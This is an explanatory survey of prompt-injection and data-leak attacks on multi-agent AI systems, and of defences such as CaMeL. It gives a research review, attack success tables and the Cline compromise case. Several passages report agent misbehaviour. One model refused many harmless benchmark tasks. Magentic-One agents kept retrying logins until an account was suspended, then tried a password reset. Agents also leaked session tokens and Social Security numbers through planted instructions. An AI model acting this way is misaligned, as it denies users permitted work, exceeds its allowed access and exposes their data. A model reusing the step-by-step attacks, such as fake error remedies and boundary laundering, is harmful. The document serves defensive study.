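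Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in the first agent's own instructions, the agent deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions, stopped nearly all infections. It still worked when the team developed new texts to defeat it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded their partners to delete the text. This fits the result for LLM Tagging, since a label identifies who sent a message but not what kind of message to refuse.

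The virus chain is only a rough model of a working pipeline. Its agents mostly had no task, and when the researchers gave them coding work, infected agents often focused on it and didn't spread the text. Pipeline agents always have a task, which should make them less likely to spread the text. But the software automatically delivers each agent's output to the next, so an infected agent can't fail to make contact.

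Agents have also refused in less controlled tests. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than an agent's owner tried more than 14 variations of a request to broadcast an injected instruction to other agents, and the agent refused them all. This is encouraging, but it covers only one agent and one kind of attempt.

False information may pass down a pipeline more easily than commands. *From Spark to Fire* includes tests on one-way chains of five agents, with 20 trials for each topology. The final attack success rate was 96.1% in a system built with LangChain, a framework for language-model applications, and 94.4% in MetaGPT. A summarising agent has good reason to drop an order unrelated to its task, but it is meant to keep facts, and a planted falsehood looks like a fact. An attacker who only needs the system to accept a false claim may therefore not need self-copying text.

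### A bias that spreads without an instruction

All these attacks leave readable text in the messages, so a filter or a suspicious agent can catch them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for influence that leaves no such trace. They used subliminal prompting, in which apparently unrelated text shifts a model's preferences. In some models, for example, an instruction to love a particular three-digit number also makes the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

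The team tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those with the strongest effects. They then told the first of six agents to favour one of these numbers and spread its enthusiasm, and gave the other five ordinary instructions. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded conversations in which an agent had mentioned the target animal, which were under 1% of the total.

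The experiment tested a one-way chain, in which each agent wrote only to the next, and a two-way chain, in which the last agent's reply travelled back through all the others to the first. The results were much the same.

Talking about any number could change the agents' answers, so the fairest comparison is with conversations about random numbers. The table gives the results for lions in the one-way chain, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

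| Position in chain | "Lion" answers relative to random numbers, average of ten chosen numbers | Same, strongest number |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.2 times | 65.6 times |
| Second | 6.3 times | 24.7 times |
| Third | 5.0 times | 23.9 times |
| Fourth | 3.3 times | 7.5 times |
| Fifth | 2.0 times | 5.5 times |
| Sixth | 2.1 times | 6.3 times |

The bias weakened along the chain but was still present at the end. Lions were one of the stronger cases. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

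The evidence is much weaker for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what an AI system's developers intend. The researchers looked for numbers that made agents more or less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, and tested those numbers in a one-way chain of three agents. With normal instructions and no conversation, the model answered 78.7% of the questions correctly. After conversations about the "deceitful" numbers, the third agent averaged 73.8%, compared with 74.2% after conversations about the "truthful" ones. Accuracy fell by more than four points with either kind of number, and the difference between the two kinds was only 0.4 points. *Thought Virus* was originally subtitled "Viral Misalignment via Subliminal Prompting", but the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML has "Spreading Subliminal Biases" instead, which describes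 the results better.

This attack also starts with more access than Lee and Tiwari's. Weckbecker and colleagues rewrote the first agent's system prompt, which someone who controls only a web page can't do. They suspect that an injection could have the same effect but did not test it. The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so a pipeline that uses different models at different stages should be harder to bias this way. The finding matters mainly for defence, because a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find none in a conversation about a favourite number.

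### What a fixed order protects

In a pipeline, the builder fixes the order in which the agents run. Text from a web page can change what an agent writes, but not which agent receives that output. An injected instruction therefore can't add an agent to the sequence, skip one or call one twice, as it might by misleading an orchestrator.

If no link runs backwards, the instruction also can't reach any agent that has already finished. A builder can therefore put sensitive steps first. An agent that changes a customer's records before another agent opens a web page will never act on instructions from that page. But the records can still leak if the first agent passes them to agents that the page can influence.

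With a fixed order, the builder also knows where to put a check. Everything the executor receives from the other agents comes through the coder, so a filter between the two can check all of it. Distance from the infected agent may also help. In another test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six coding agents shared a project, and one of them started out infected. The infection spread much less when that agent could write to only one other, which then had to pass the text to the rest. However, the texts were developed for a network without this bottleneck, and an attacker who knew about it could prepare for it.

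The protection covers only the order of the agents. During its turn, each agent still chooses among its own tools, and injected text can influence that choice. Lee and Tiwari's attack works even when every agent acts in the order the builder intended. Some pipelines also let information skip a stage. In MetaGPT, an instruction planted in the requirements can reach the engineer through the shared pool even if the architect leaves it out of the design.

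### The Cline release process

A side route of this kind led to a real compromise in February 2026, when someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent that many software developers install on their computers. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of how it happened.

Only one stage of the process was an AI agent. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people submit on the code-hosting site GitHub. Claude could also run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and so write text that the agent would read. Its permissions on GitHub were narrow, and it couldn't change Cline's source code.

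The stage that published nightly test versions was ordinary automation with no language model. It held publishing credentials that, according to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), were as powerful as those for full releases. The two stages sent each other no messages, but they shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep to save time. An attacker who misled Claude into running commands could tamper with the cache, and the publishing job would then load the altered files and expose its credentials.

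Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and reported it on 1 January. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong credential for npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. That version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts downloads at about 4,000. Rizwan reports that the package contained no malicious code.

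The flaw itself is more certain than how the attacker obtained the credential. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's project. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows another account opening and closing test issues on the real project on 31 January, which suggests someone else had found the flaw before Khan published it.

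A diagram of Cline's agents would have shown a single unconnected agent, but the path to the credentials ran through shared storage. The attacker didn't need to control which job ran next, because the publishing job ran every night. Cline has since removed the AI sorting stage and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It has also replaced its long-lived npm credentials with a system that ties each release to a specific automated job.

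## A web page that misdirects an orchestrator into running code

In a pipeline, text on a web page can change what an agent writes but not which agent runs next. An orchestrator chooses the next agent during the task, partly based on what its sub-agents report. Triedman and colleagues showed that an attacker can write a web page that influences those reports and gets the system to run a program of the attacker's choosing. They call this control-flow hijacking because the attacker changes which agents the system calls and in what order.

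### How Magentic-One decides what to do next

One of the orchestrators they attacked belongs to Magentic-One, the star-shaped system from Microsoft Research. Fourney and colleagues describe an orchestrator that keeps two sets of notes. The task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses, and a plain-language plan that assigns steps to agents. The plan is a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the sub-agents have to follow exactly. The progress ledger contains the orchestrator's answers to the five set questions it considers before each step.

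The orchestrator also counts the steps in which the team repeats itself or makes no progress. Until the count exceeds a limit (two in the published experiments), it picks another agent and gives it an instruction. Past the limit, it reviews what went wrong and what it has learned, then rewrites its facts and its plan. Every agent clears its memory of the conversation and the team starts again.

This persistence makes the system more useful. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for browsing, reading files and writing code, performance fell by 31% when Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should speak next. The agents also found ways around obstacles. When the researchers removed the coder and the terminal, the file reader read through a program and predicted its output.

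Some of these workarounds were unwelcome. During development, a configuration mistake prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. The agents treated the error as a problem to solve. No attacker was involved in this case, but one could exploit the same behavior by faking an error.

### Errors that arrive as text

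Triedman and colleagues distinguish data from metadata, which explains why an invented error works. If a user asks for prices, the prices are data and end up in the answer. A report that the page failed to load is metadata and helps determine the orchestrator's next call.

Conventional software usually keeps content separate from error reports. A program that opens a file gets either the contents or an error from the operating system, and a file can't produce such an error just by containing the word "error". Magentic-One's web agent instead sends the orchestrator a screenshot and a written description of the page, so a real browser error and a picture of one on a hostile page can arrive in the same form.

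A builder could restrict the web agent to a few fixed status codes produced by the browser software, but many obstacles don't fit a code. For example, a site may have a sentence giving the new address of figures that have moved, and a useful orchestrator has to be able to act on that sentence.

### The attack, step by step

In the star version of the four-agent example, the planner is the orchestrator. The attack then runs as follows:

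1. The user asks for a summary of a web page, which is a harmless request.
2. The planner sends the reader to the page.
3. The page contains text that imitates an error message and presents running some code as the remedy.
4. The reader reports the error and the remedy to the planner.
5. The planner concludes that the task is blocked and tells the executor to apply the remedy.
6. The executor runs the attacker's program with the user's permissions.

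The attack doesn't require the agent that reads the page to obey it. The agent can simply do its job and describe accurately what the page displays, so testing it alone for resistance to injected instructions may reveal nothing wrong. The attacker also has less need of the self-copying text that Lee and Tiwari used in pipelines, because an agent that hits an obstacle is supposed to report it.

By step 5 the planner has become a confused deputy, because it uses its access to the executor on behalf of the page's author. Hardy's compiler acted on a file name from a user of the system, whereas the page's author has no account on the machine and never contacted it.

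*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the computer security company Trail of Bits, describes agents in multi-agent systems as confused deputies "laundering malicious data from other agents". In this attack, the planner also mistakes content for a signal about the state of the task.

### How often it worked

Triedman and colleagues tested systems built with three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They used four models from 2024 and ran each variant of the attack ten times. The web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average, and in every trial against some combinations of model and system. Earlier indirect prompt injection templates, which other researchers had developed against single agents, had a success rate near zero.

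Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a variant's success rate. If the true rate is 60%, ten runs will produce four to eight successes about 90% of the time. Small differences between models or frameworks therefore mean little, but the gap between succeeding about half the time and almost never is too large to be chance.

That gap shows that the agents did not follow every instruction they read. A typical injection is an instruction to do something unrelated to the user's request, while the false error appears to offer a way to complete that request. An orchestrator that checks whether a step would help the user could therefore reject the typical injection but accept the false error.

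The false error may have succeeded more often partly because it was new, whereas developers had had time to train their models against published injection templates. If so, training could reduce its success rate too, and the 2024 figures would be a poor guide to later models. The confusion between content and status reports would remain, and attackers could exploit it in other ways.

### Warnings that did not stop the system

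Sometimes an agent recognised the danger and the system went ahead anyway. In one run that Triedman and colleagues recorded, the code-execution agent expressed doubt about what it had been given, but the code still ran. In another case, which began with an ordinary injection and no false error, one agent recognised the threat, but this did not prevent the attack.

These are individual transcripts, so they don't show how often warnings fail, but Magentic-One's design suggests why they might. None of the orchestrator's five questions is about safety. A sub-agent's refusal fits most naturally under the question of whether the team is making progress. If it isn't, the orchestrator tries another instruction, another agent or a new plan.

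Every agent clears its memory when the plan changes, so a sub-agent that had recognised the page as hostile would lose that information. The warning would survive only if the orchestrator had recorded it in the task ledger.

When a single agent refuses a request, the task stops, at least until the user asks again. In a hierarchy, the orchestrator receives a sub-agent's refusal as a message and decides what to do next, unless the builder lets sub-agents stop the run. Safety tests of individual models count a refusal as a success, so they overstate the safety of a system built from those models.

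### Whether the hierarchy is to blame

The attack does not seem to require an orchestrator that can be misdirected into calling the wrong agent. Triedman and colleagues also tested AutoGen's round-robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order, and found it about as vulnerable as the two AutoGen arrangements in which a model chooses the next agent. Those two were Magentic-One's orchestrator and Selector, which works without ledgers or a plan.

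| Arrangement | What decides who acts next | Web attack, stated average | Web attack, mean of the figures for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator with plan and ledgers | 58% | 67% |
| Selector | Model that picks the next speaker | 64% | 70% |
| Round-robin | Fixed order | 58% | 76.5% |

The last two columns should agree, but the averages stated in the paper are lower than those calculated from its figures for each model. The fixed order of round-robin gave no protection under either set of averages, and it was the most vulnerable of the three under the calculated ones. The web attack had a 100% success rate only against round-robin with GPT-4o-mini.

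A fixed order protects a system only if it also limits what each agent can see and do. The pipelines in the previous section pass each agent the output of the one before, and a builder can leave out agents that a task doesn't need. In round-robin, by contrast, the agents share a conversation, so the executor can read what the reader brought back from the web without being directed to it. The executor also gets a turn whatever the user has asked for, whereas an orchestrator handling a request for a summary might never call it.

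In such a round-robin system, the attacker doesn't need to hijack the control flow, because the route to the executor is already open. The false error only has to make running the code seem like a sensible next step. Although the agents take turns speaking, information flows among them more like it would in a mesh.

Selector has no ledgers, stall counter or formal re-planning, yet it was no safer than Magentic-One, so Magentic-One's elaborate error handling can't be the main cause either. The readiness to fix problems seems to come largely from the language models themselves, which respond to an error by looking for a remedy wherever they sit in the topology. Removing the orchestrator but keeping a shared history and a code executor removes little of the risk.

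Trail of Bits reproduced the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework that gives agents a tool for transferring control to one another. The orchestrator sends the web agent to a hostile page, and the web agent hands the code directly to the executor, which is another reason not to blame the orchestrator alone. The transfer tool adds a direct link between two points of a system that looks like a star in a diagram. The demonstration shows that the attack also works outside the three frameworks in the original study, though the company published no success rates.

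None of these tests separates the effects of shared history and adaptive error handling, because every arrangement had some of both. A cleaner experiment would keep the agents and models the same and vary only what the executor can read. If the attack's success rate dropped sharply when the executor saw only the user's request and a checked program, shared history would be the larger problem.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026 models

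Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so there is no current success rate for misdirecting an orchestrator into running code. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests of planted instructions on newer agents doing legal document tasks, with success rates from 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% against GPT-5.2. Those agents had no orchestrator and did not run code.

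*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) reports the nearest measurement. It compares a single agent with a group of agents built with CrewAI, using the same tasks, tools and hostile web pages for both. In the group, a dispatcher chose a specialist for each task, and the specialists could then delegate to one another, so the group was a mixture of a hierarchy and a peer network.

One of their attacks, Header Heist, also relies on a fake fix for an error. The user asks the system to buy a product, and the shop's checkout fails. An attacker has posted the fake fix on a forum, and it leads the agents to save their session data (the tokens that keep a user logged in) and upload it to a site the attacker controls. Each figure below covers 36 runs.

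| Model | Success against a single agent | Success against several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |

Splitting the work among agents made three of the four models more vulnerable. The increase was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted best as a single agent. Malla and Siby attribute the added vulnerability partly to lost context. The file agent fetched the session data and reported back, but when another agent later asked it to upload the file, it no longer had the context showing that the contents were sensitive. A single agent carries out both steps and can connect them.

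GPT-5.2 showed the opposite result. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks that the researchers examined in the two GPT models' multi-agent runs, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a necessary tool, so the result was not due to GPT-5.2's agents becoming more careful. The same confusion would make the system fail at legitimate tasks, and fixing it might raise the attack's success rate.

The pooled figures also combine runs with different standing instructions. In a third of the runs, Malla and Siby added security rules, such as a rule to ignore directions found in outside web content. All 21 successful attacks on the Claude Sonnet 4.6 group came from the 24 runs without these rules, a success rate of about 88%. The rules barely helped the GPT-5.2 group. CrewAI's reasoning mode, which makes an agent plan before it acts, raised the attack success rate against the GPT-5.2 group from 33% to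 75%. In some multi-agent runs, the agents treated the attacker's task more firmly as a real requirement after planning.

Warnings failed to prevent leaks here as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of runs, counting both the single agent and the group, yet the attack succeeded in 32%. The system must therefore have both leaked the data and issued a warning in at least 19 of the 72 runs. The researchers looked for warnings in the final answer, so a user could receive one after the session data had leaked.

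A second attack, Telephone Loop, targets the control flow more directly. One hostile site gets an agent to reveal its role and involve a second agent. Another site then tells the second agent to hand a task back to the first, which is still waiting for a reply. CrewAI can't resolve this loop, so the run crashes. Without the added rules or reasoning mode, the attack worked in every run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 83% with GPT-5.2 and in 58% with GPT-5.4. It never worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose agents usually stopped before reaching the second site, although they had already revealed their role to the first.

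These results show that newer models can still let a web page determine what a group of agents does next. None of the attacks involved code execution, so the results don't give a rate for it. In Header Heist, the user told the agents to look for fixes online and apply them, which made the forum's advice look more legitimate than it would in an ordinary shopping task. But the single agent received the same instruction, so this doesn't explain why three of the models did worse in a group.

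### Putting a check between the report and the code

When they published Magentic-One in 2024, Fourney and colleagues warned of this general kind of attack, in which attackers plant instructions in outside material. They recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible and requiring human approval before costly or irreversible actions. Running a program from a web page is an obvious case for such approval.

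A later system with a similar orchestrator, described in *Magentic-UI* (2025), asks for the user's approval when it changes its plan. This would expose a false error that leads to a new plan, but might miss one that the orchestrator handles within the current step by choosing a different agent or changing an instruction. The approval request would also have to mention that the code came from the page, because "Run the code needed to open the page" could seem routine to the user.

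Trail of Bits recommends putting the check in the orchestration software, outside any language model. Each input would carry a record of where it came from, and every agent that handled the input would add to that record. The software could then refuse a forbidden transition, such as from web content to the code executor, even if the orchestrator had been misled into requesting it. Such a rule would block step 5 of the four-agent attack.

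The company's other demonstrations show how easily a narrower check fails. In one, the web agent uses a second model to inspect web content. The attacker gets past it by putting the instruction in the web address, which the second model doesn't examine. In another, a hostile page gets the web agent to save a false memory that the user wants any code it finds handed to the executor. The attack takes effect when the agent later visits a different page. A record of sources would therefore have to cover addresses and stored memories as well as page content, and last from one request to the next.

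A strict rule would also block some legitimate work, such as running an installation command that the user wanted the system to find online. The system would then have to ask the user or fail. Fourney and colleagues mention a more rigid design, in which the orchestrator writes its plan as a program and follows it strictly. If it wrote the plan before any agent opened a web page, an error report could no longer add a call to the executor, but the system would also be less able to recover from real errors. CaMeL, a defence unrelated to the role-playing system CAMEL, uses a similar separation of planning from untrusted content, and Trail of Bits considers controls of this type the most promising.

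## An orchestrator that leaks data although each agent is protected

An attacker can get an orchestrator to leak private data without making it run any code. Access controls don't prevent this if they check only which user is asking. Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully prevent it either, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach the next agent as an instruction.

### A planted record and a privileged user

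In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small star of agents, of a kind that companies use to query their records. An orchestrator takes the user's question, a database agent turns it into a query, and a notification agent sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and a private table that includes their Social Security numbers.

What the database agent can read depends on who is using the system. If the user lacks the necessary privileges, the agent can't open the private table or even find out that it exists. An attacker without those privileges therefore gets nothing by asking for the numbers, however cleverly they phrase the request. Instead, the attacker plants text in the public table and waits:

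1. The attacker puts an instruction in a public text field, such as the name of a department.
2. A user with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
3. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer. It is now working for a privileged user, so it can open the private table, and it fetches the numbers.
4. Its reply gives the orchestrator the numbers along with an instruction to email them to the attacker's address.
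5. The orchestrator passes this on to the notification agent, which sends the email.

The access control works throughout, since only a user who is entitled to see the private table can open it. The database agent is a confused deputy that uses the privileged user's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the department name. Naik and colleagues do not specify how the attacker's text gets into the database. The attacker might be a junior employee who can edit public records, or a customer whose complaint the company files automatically.

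### How often the numbers leaked

The team tested ten attacks on five models released in 2025. Each attack had one version for an attacker who knows the layout of the database and another for an attacker who doesn't. The team ran each version ten times for every combination of five ordinary questions and three database sizes, which made 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

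| Model | Queries per leak, layout known | Queries per leak, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The ranges cover the three database sizes, which made no consistent difference. Keeping the layout secret slowed the attacks but did not stop them.

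Claude Sonnet 4 had a perfect record only against leaks by email. In another test, the system had no notification agent, and the planted instructions were to put the numbers in the public table instead. Claude Sonnet 4 then leaked them about once in every 9 to 12 queries when the attacker knew the layout. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training against phishing had made it less likely to send data to unfamiliar email addresses. If so, that training did not protect against data theft in general.

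The team also combined its most and least resistant models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the sub-agents, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the models swapped, it leaked at most once in 84 queries. Paraphrasing often stops an injection in a pipeline, but here GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase hid the purpose of the planted instruction, so the orchestrator did not detect it. A resistant orchestrator gives little protection if a less resistant model reads the untrusted text and reports on it.

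### The same weakness in a commercial product

The security company AppOmni found a similar problem in Now Assist, a set of AI agents sold by the business software company ServiceNow. An AppOmni researcher created an account that could open support tickets but not read other people's, and put an instruction in a new ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent brought in a more powerful agent. Together they copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the researcher's ticket, where the researcher could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on.

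By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who starts the task, not those of whoever wrote the text they read, and the software puts them into shared teams where they can discover one another. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and has since clarified the risks in its documentation. AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool and keeping harmless agents in separate teams from powerful ones. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

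### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a defence published in 2025, tries to make this kind of attack impossible for a single agent instead of training a model to resist it. It develops the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and divides an agent into three parts:

- A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that says which tools to call and in what order. It never sees what the tools return.
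- A quarantined model reads untrusted data, for instance to summarise a document or find an address in it. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the document can distort its answer but can't make it send an email.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and can check each tool call against security policies, such as a rule against emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

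*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. AgentDojo is a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that its protection doesn't hold when an orchestrator and its sub-agents each run their own copy.

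### Three protected agents and a list of job applicants

The demonstration uses the same three roles as OMNI-LEAK. The user asks the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the information to an outside address. All three agents run CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the planning model and the quarantined model.

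The orchestrator's planner writes a program with three steps. The program requests the applicant records from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarise them, and tells the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The planted instruction is in the records and is carried into the summary, but neither the orchestrator's planner nor the database agent's planner receives it, so both keep to their plans.

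The orchestrator's program then inserts the summary into its message to the notification agent. CaMeL treats whoever calls an agent as that agent's user, here the orchestrator. The notification agent's planner therefore treats the whole message, including the planted instruction, as a trusted request.

| Agent | What its planner reads | Plan without the planted text | Plan with the planted text |
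|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | Get records, summarise them, have them sent to Julie | The same |
| Database agent | A fixed question from the orchestrator | Read the applicant table | The same |
| Notification agent | The orchestrator's message, including the summary | Send the summary to Julie on Slack | Send it to Julie, then email it to the attacker |

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. None of the three copies of CaMeL malfunctions. The orchestrator's copy has a record that the summary came from a database, but the message doesn't include that information, and the notification agent's copy can't get it any other way.

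This is a form of the control-flow hijacking that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated, but the attacker doesn't have to mislead the orchestrator. The orchestrator already planned to call the notification agent, and it makes the same call with or without the planted text.

### When control-flow integrity carries over

The property that fails here is control-flow integrity, a term from conventional computer security. Peters-Gill and colleagues define it in terms of a control-flow plan, a program fixed in advance that determines which tools run and in what order, depending on what earlier tools return. An agent or system has control-flow integrity if its actions stay within a plan derived only from the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of its tools. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan runs but can't add a new branch.

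CaMeL gives a single agent control-flow integrity. The study's formal result covers hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, and parents call their children as if they were tools. Such a hierarchy lacks control-flow integrity if it has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, even when every agent has it individually.

The proof relies on an "expressivity assumption" about what users can ask for. For every tool an agent has, some instruction must lead the agent to call the tool and return the result. For any two tools, some instruction must also lead the agent to call one and use its result in a call to the other. Sub-agents count as tools, and the two tools may be the same.

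Now take an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data. It must have either a child or a parent:

- If it has a child, some instruction makes it call the tool and put the result into its request to the child. The child's planner then reads untrusted text as instructions.
- If it has a parent, some instruction makes the parent ask it for the tool's result, then call it again with a question based on that result. The agent's own planner then reads the text that it was protected from the first time.

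The assumption is easy to accept, because people use orchestrators to pass one agent's results to another. A builder could make it false, for example by allowing the orchestrator to send the database agent only questions from a fixed list, but that would make the system much less flexible. The result also shows only that some instruction exposes the system.

The second case helps in judging another of the study's experiments, in which every agent in the OMNI-LEAK system ran CaMeL and none of five attacks succeeded. They failed because the database agent's planner never saw the planted text, so it couldn't add a query to the private table. But five attempts are very few, and the study doesn't report how often attacks succeed against the same model, GPT-5.2, without CaMeL. The formal result also suggests a way around the protection. If the user's request required a follow-up question based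 on the database agent's first answer, that question could carry the planted text to the agent's planner.

Safe components can also form an unsafe system outside CaMeL. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models agents that can send each other numbers and constructs pairs in which each agent is safe on every possible input but the two together are not. Testing agents one at a time therefore can't establish that a system of them is safe.

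### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose an extension, multi-CaMeL, that changes how a parent calls a child. Instead of a single message, the parent sends a plain-language instruction and a separate set of named values. The child's planner receives the instruction and is told that the values exist, but does not see what they contain. The planner's program fetches the values while it runs.

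In the job applicant example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the attached content to the attached recipient, and would supply the summary and Julie's name as values. The summary would still contain the planted instruction, and Julie would receive it on Slack, but the notification agent's planner would never read it.

The orchestrator's planner is told to use the two channels this way, but the protection doesn't depend on the planner obeying, because the interpreter rejects any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from as it passes between agents, so a system-wide policy can still apply several agents later.

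Under this rule, each agent's plan depends only on trusted text. Replacing every call to a child agent with that child's plan gives one plan for the whole system, and content from web pages or database records cannot add steps to it.

### A broken guarantee and a rate of 0.2%

The team adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo to measure the difference. They divided the tools for each of its four kinds of task among two to four sub-agents and put an orchestrator above them. They tested each model on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction. The table shows attack success rates.

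| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Using CaMeL in each agent stopped almost every attack, even though it provably does not give the whole system control-flow integrity. Both findings can be true because a guarantee must hold for every request a user might make and every text an attacker might plant, so one exception breaks it. The 0.2% is an average over a fixed list of tasks and attacks, most of which did not test the weak point.

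When each agent runs CaMeL, an attack succeeds only if the user's task leads the orchestrator to put untrusted text into a message to a sub-agent, that sub-agent has the tools the attacker needs, and its planner follows the planted instruction. For example, an instruction to send a Slack message has no effect if it reaches only the agent that handles web pages. The study doesn't count how many combinations met the first two conditions, so the low rate may partly reflect how rarely those conditions were met.

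The percentages correspond to nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, five against GPT-4.1 and four against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine crossed an agent boundary in the same way as the job applicant example. An attacker who knew this could target tasks that pass text between agents, such as forwarding a summary, and might succeed far more often than once in 500 attempts.

Even a rate that low can matter if the planted text stays in place, because later queries can still trigger it. Naik and colleagues point out that at one leak in 500 queries (also 0.2%), a company with 100 employees could lose sensitive data within five days. This implies that each employee makes one query a day that could trigger the attack. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak in those five days is about 63%. A leak would probably take longer at a real company, since many employees would lack access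 to the private data and many questions would never touch the planted record.

The 0.0% for multi-CaMeL is also uncertain. With no successes in 949 runs, the true rate for a given model could still be as high as about 0.4%, and this range overlaps with the range for CaMeL in each agent. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is that it closes the route that all nine successful attacks took.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its results show no security benefit from either version. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and in a large public competition, people who could adapt their attacks had some success against every frontier model they tried.

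### The cost in completed tasks

Both versions of CaMeL prevented agents from completing many ordinary tasks. These are the completion rates on MultiAgentDojo's 97 tasks when nobody was attacking.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
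| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL as modest. That is fair for their other benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. CaMeL in each agent lowered completion on that benchmark by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only 3.2 more. On MultiAgentDojo, the further drop averaged 8.7 points, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed over a third fewer tasks than with CaMeL in each agent.

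Stronger models' completion rates generally fell less. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, which makes its results hard to interpret. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% under either version. GPT-5.5 lost about 20 points under multi-CaMeL, or nearly a quarter of the tasks it had completed without it. The benchmark doesn't contain the attacks that multi-CaMeL is meant to stop, so these figures don't measure the protection it provides.

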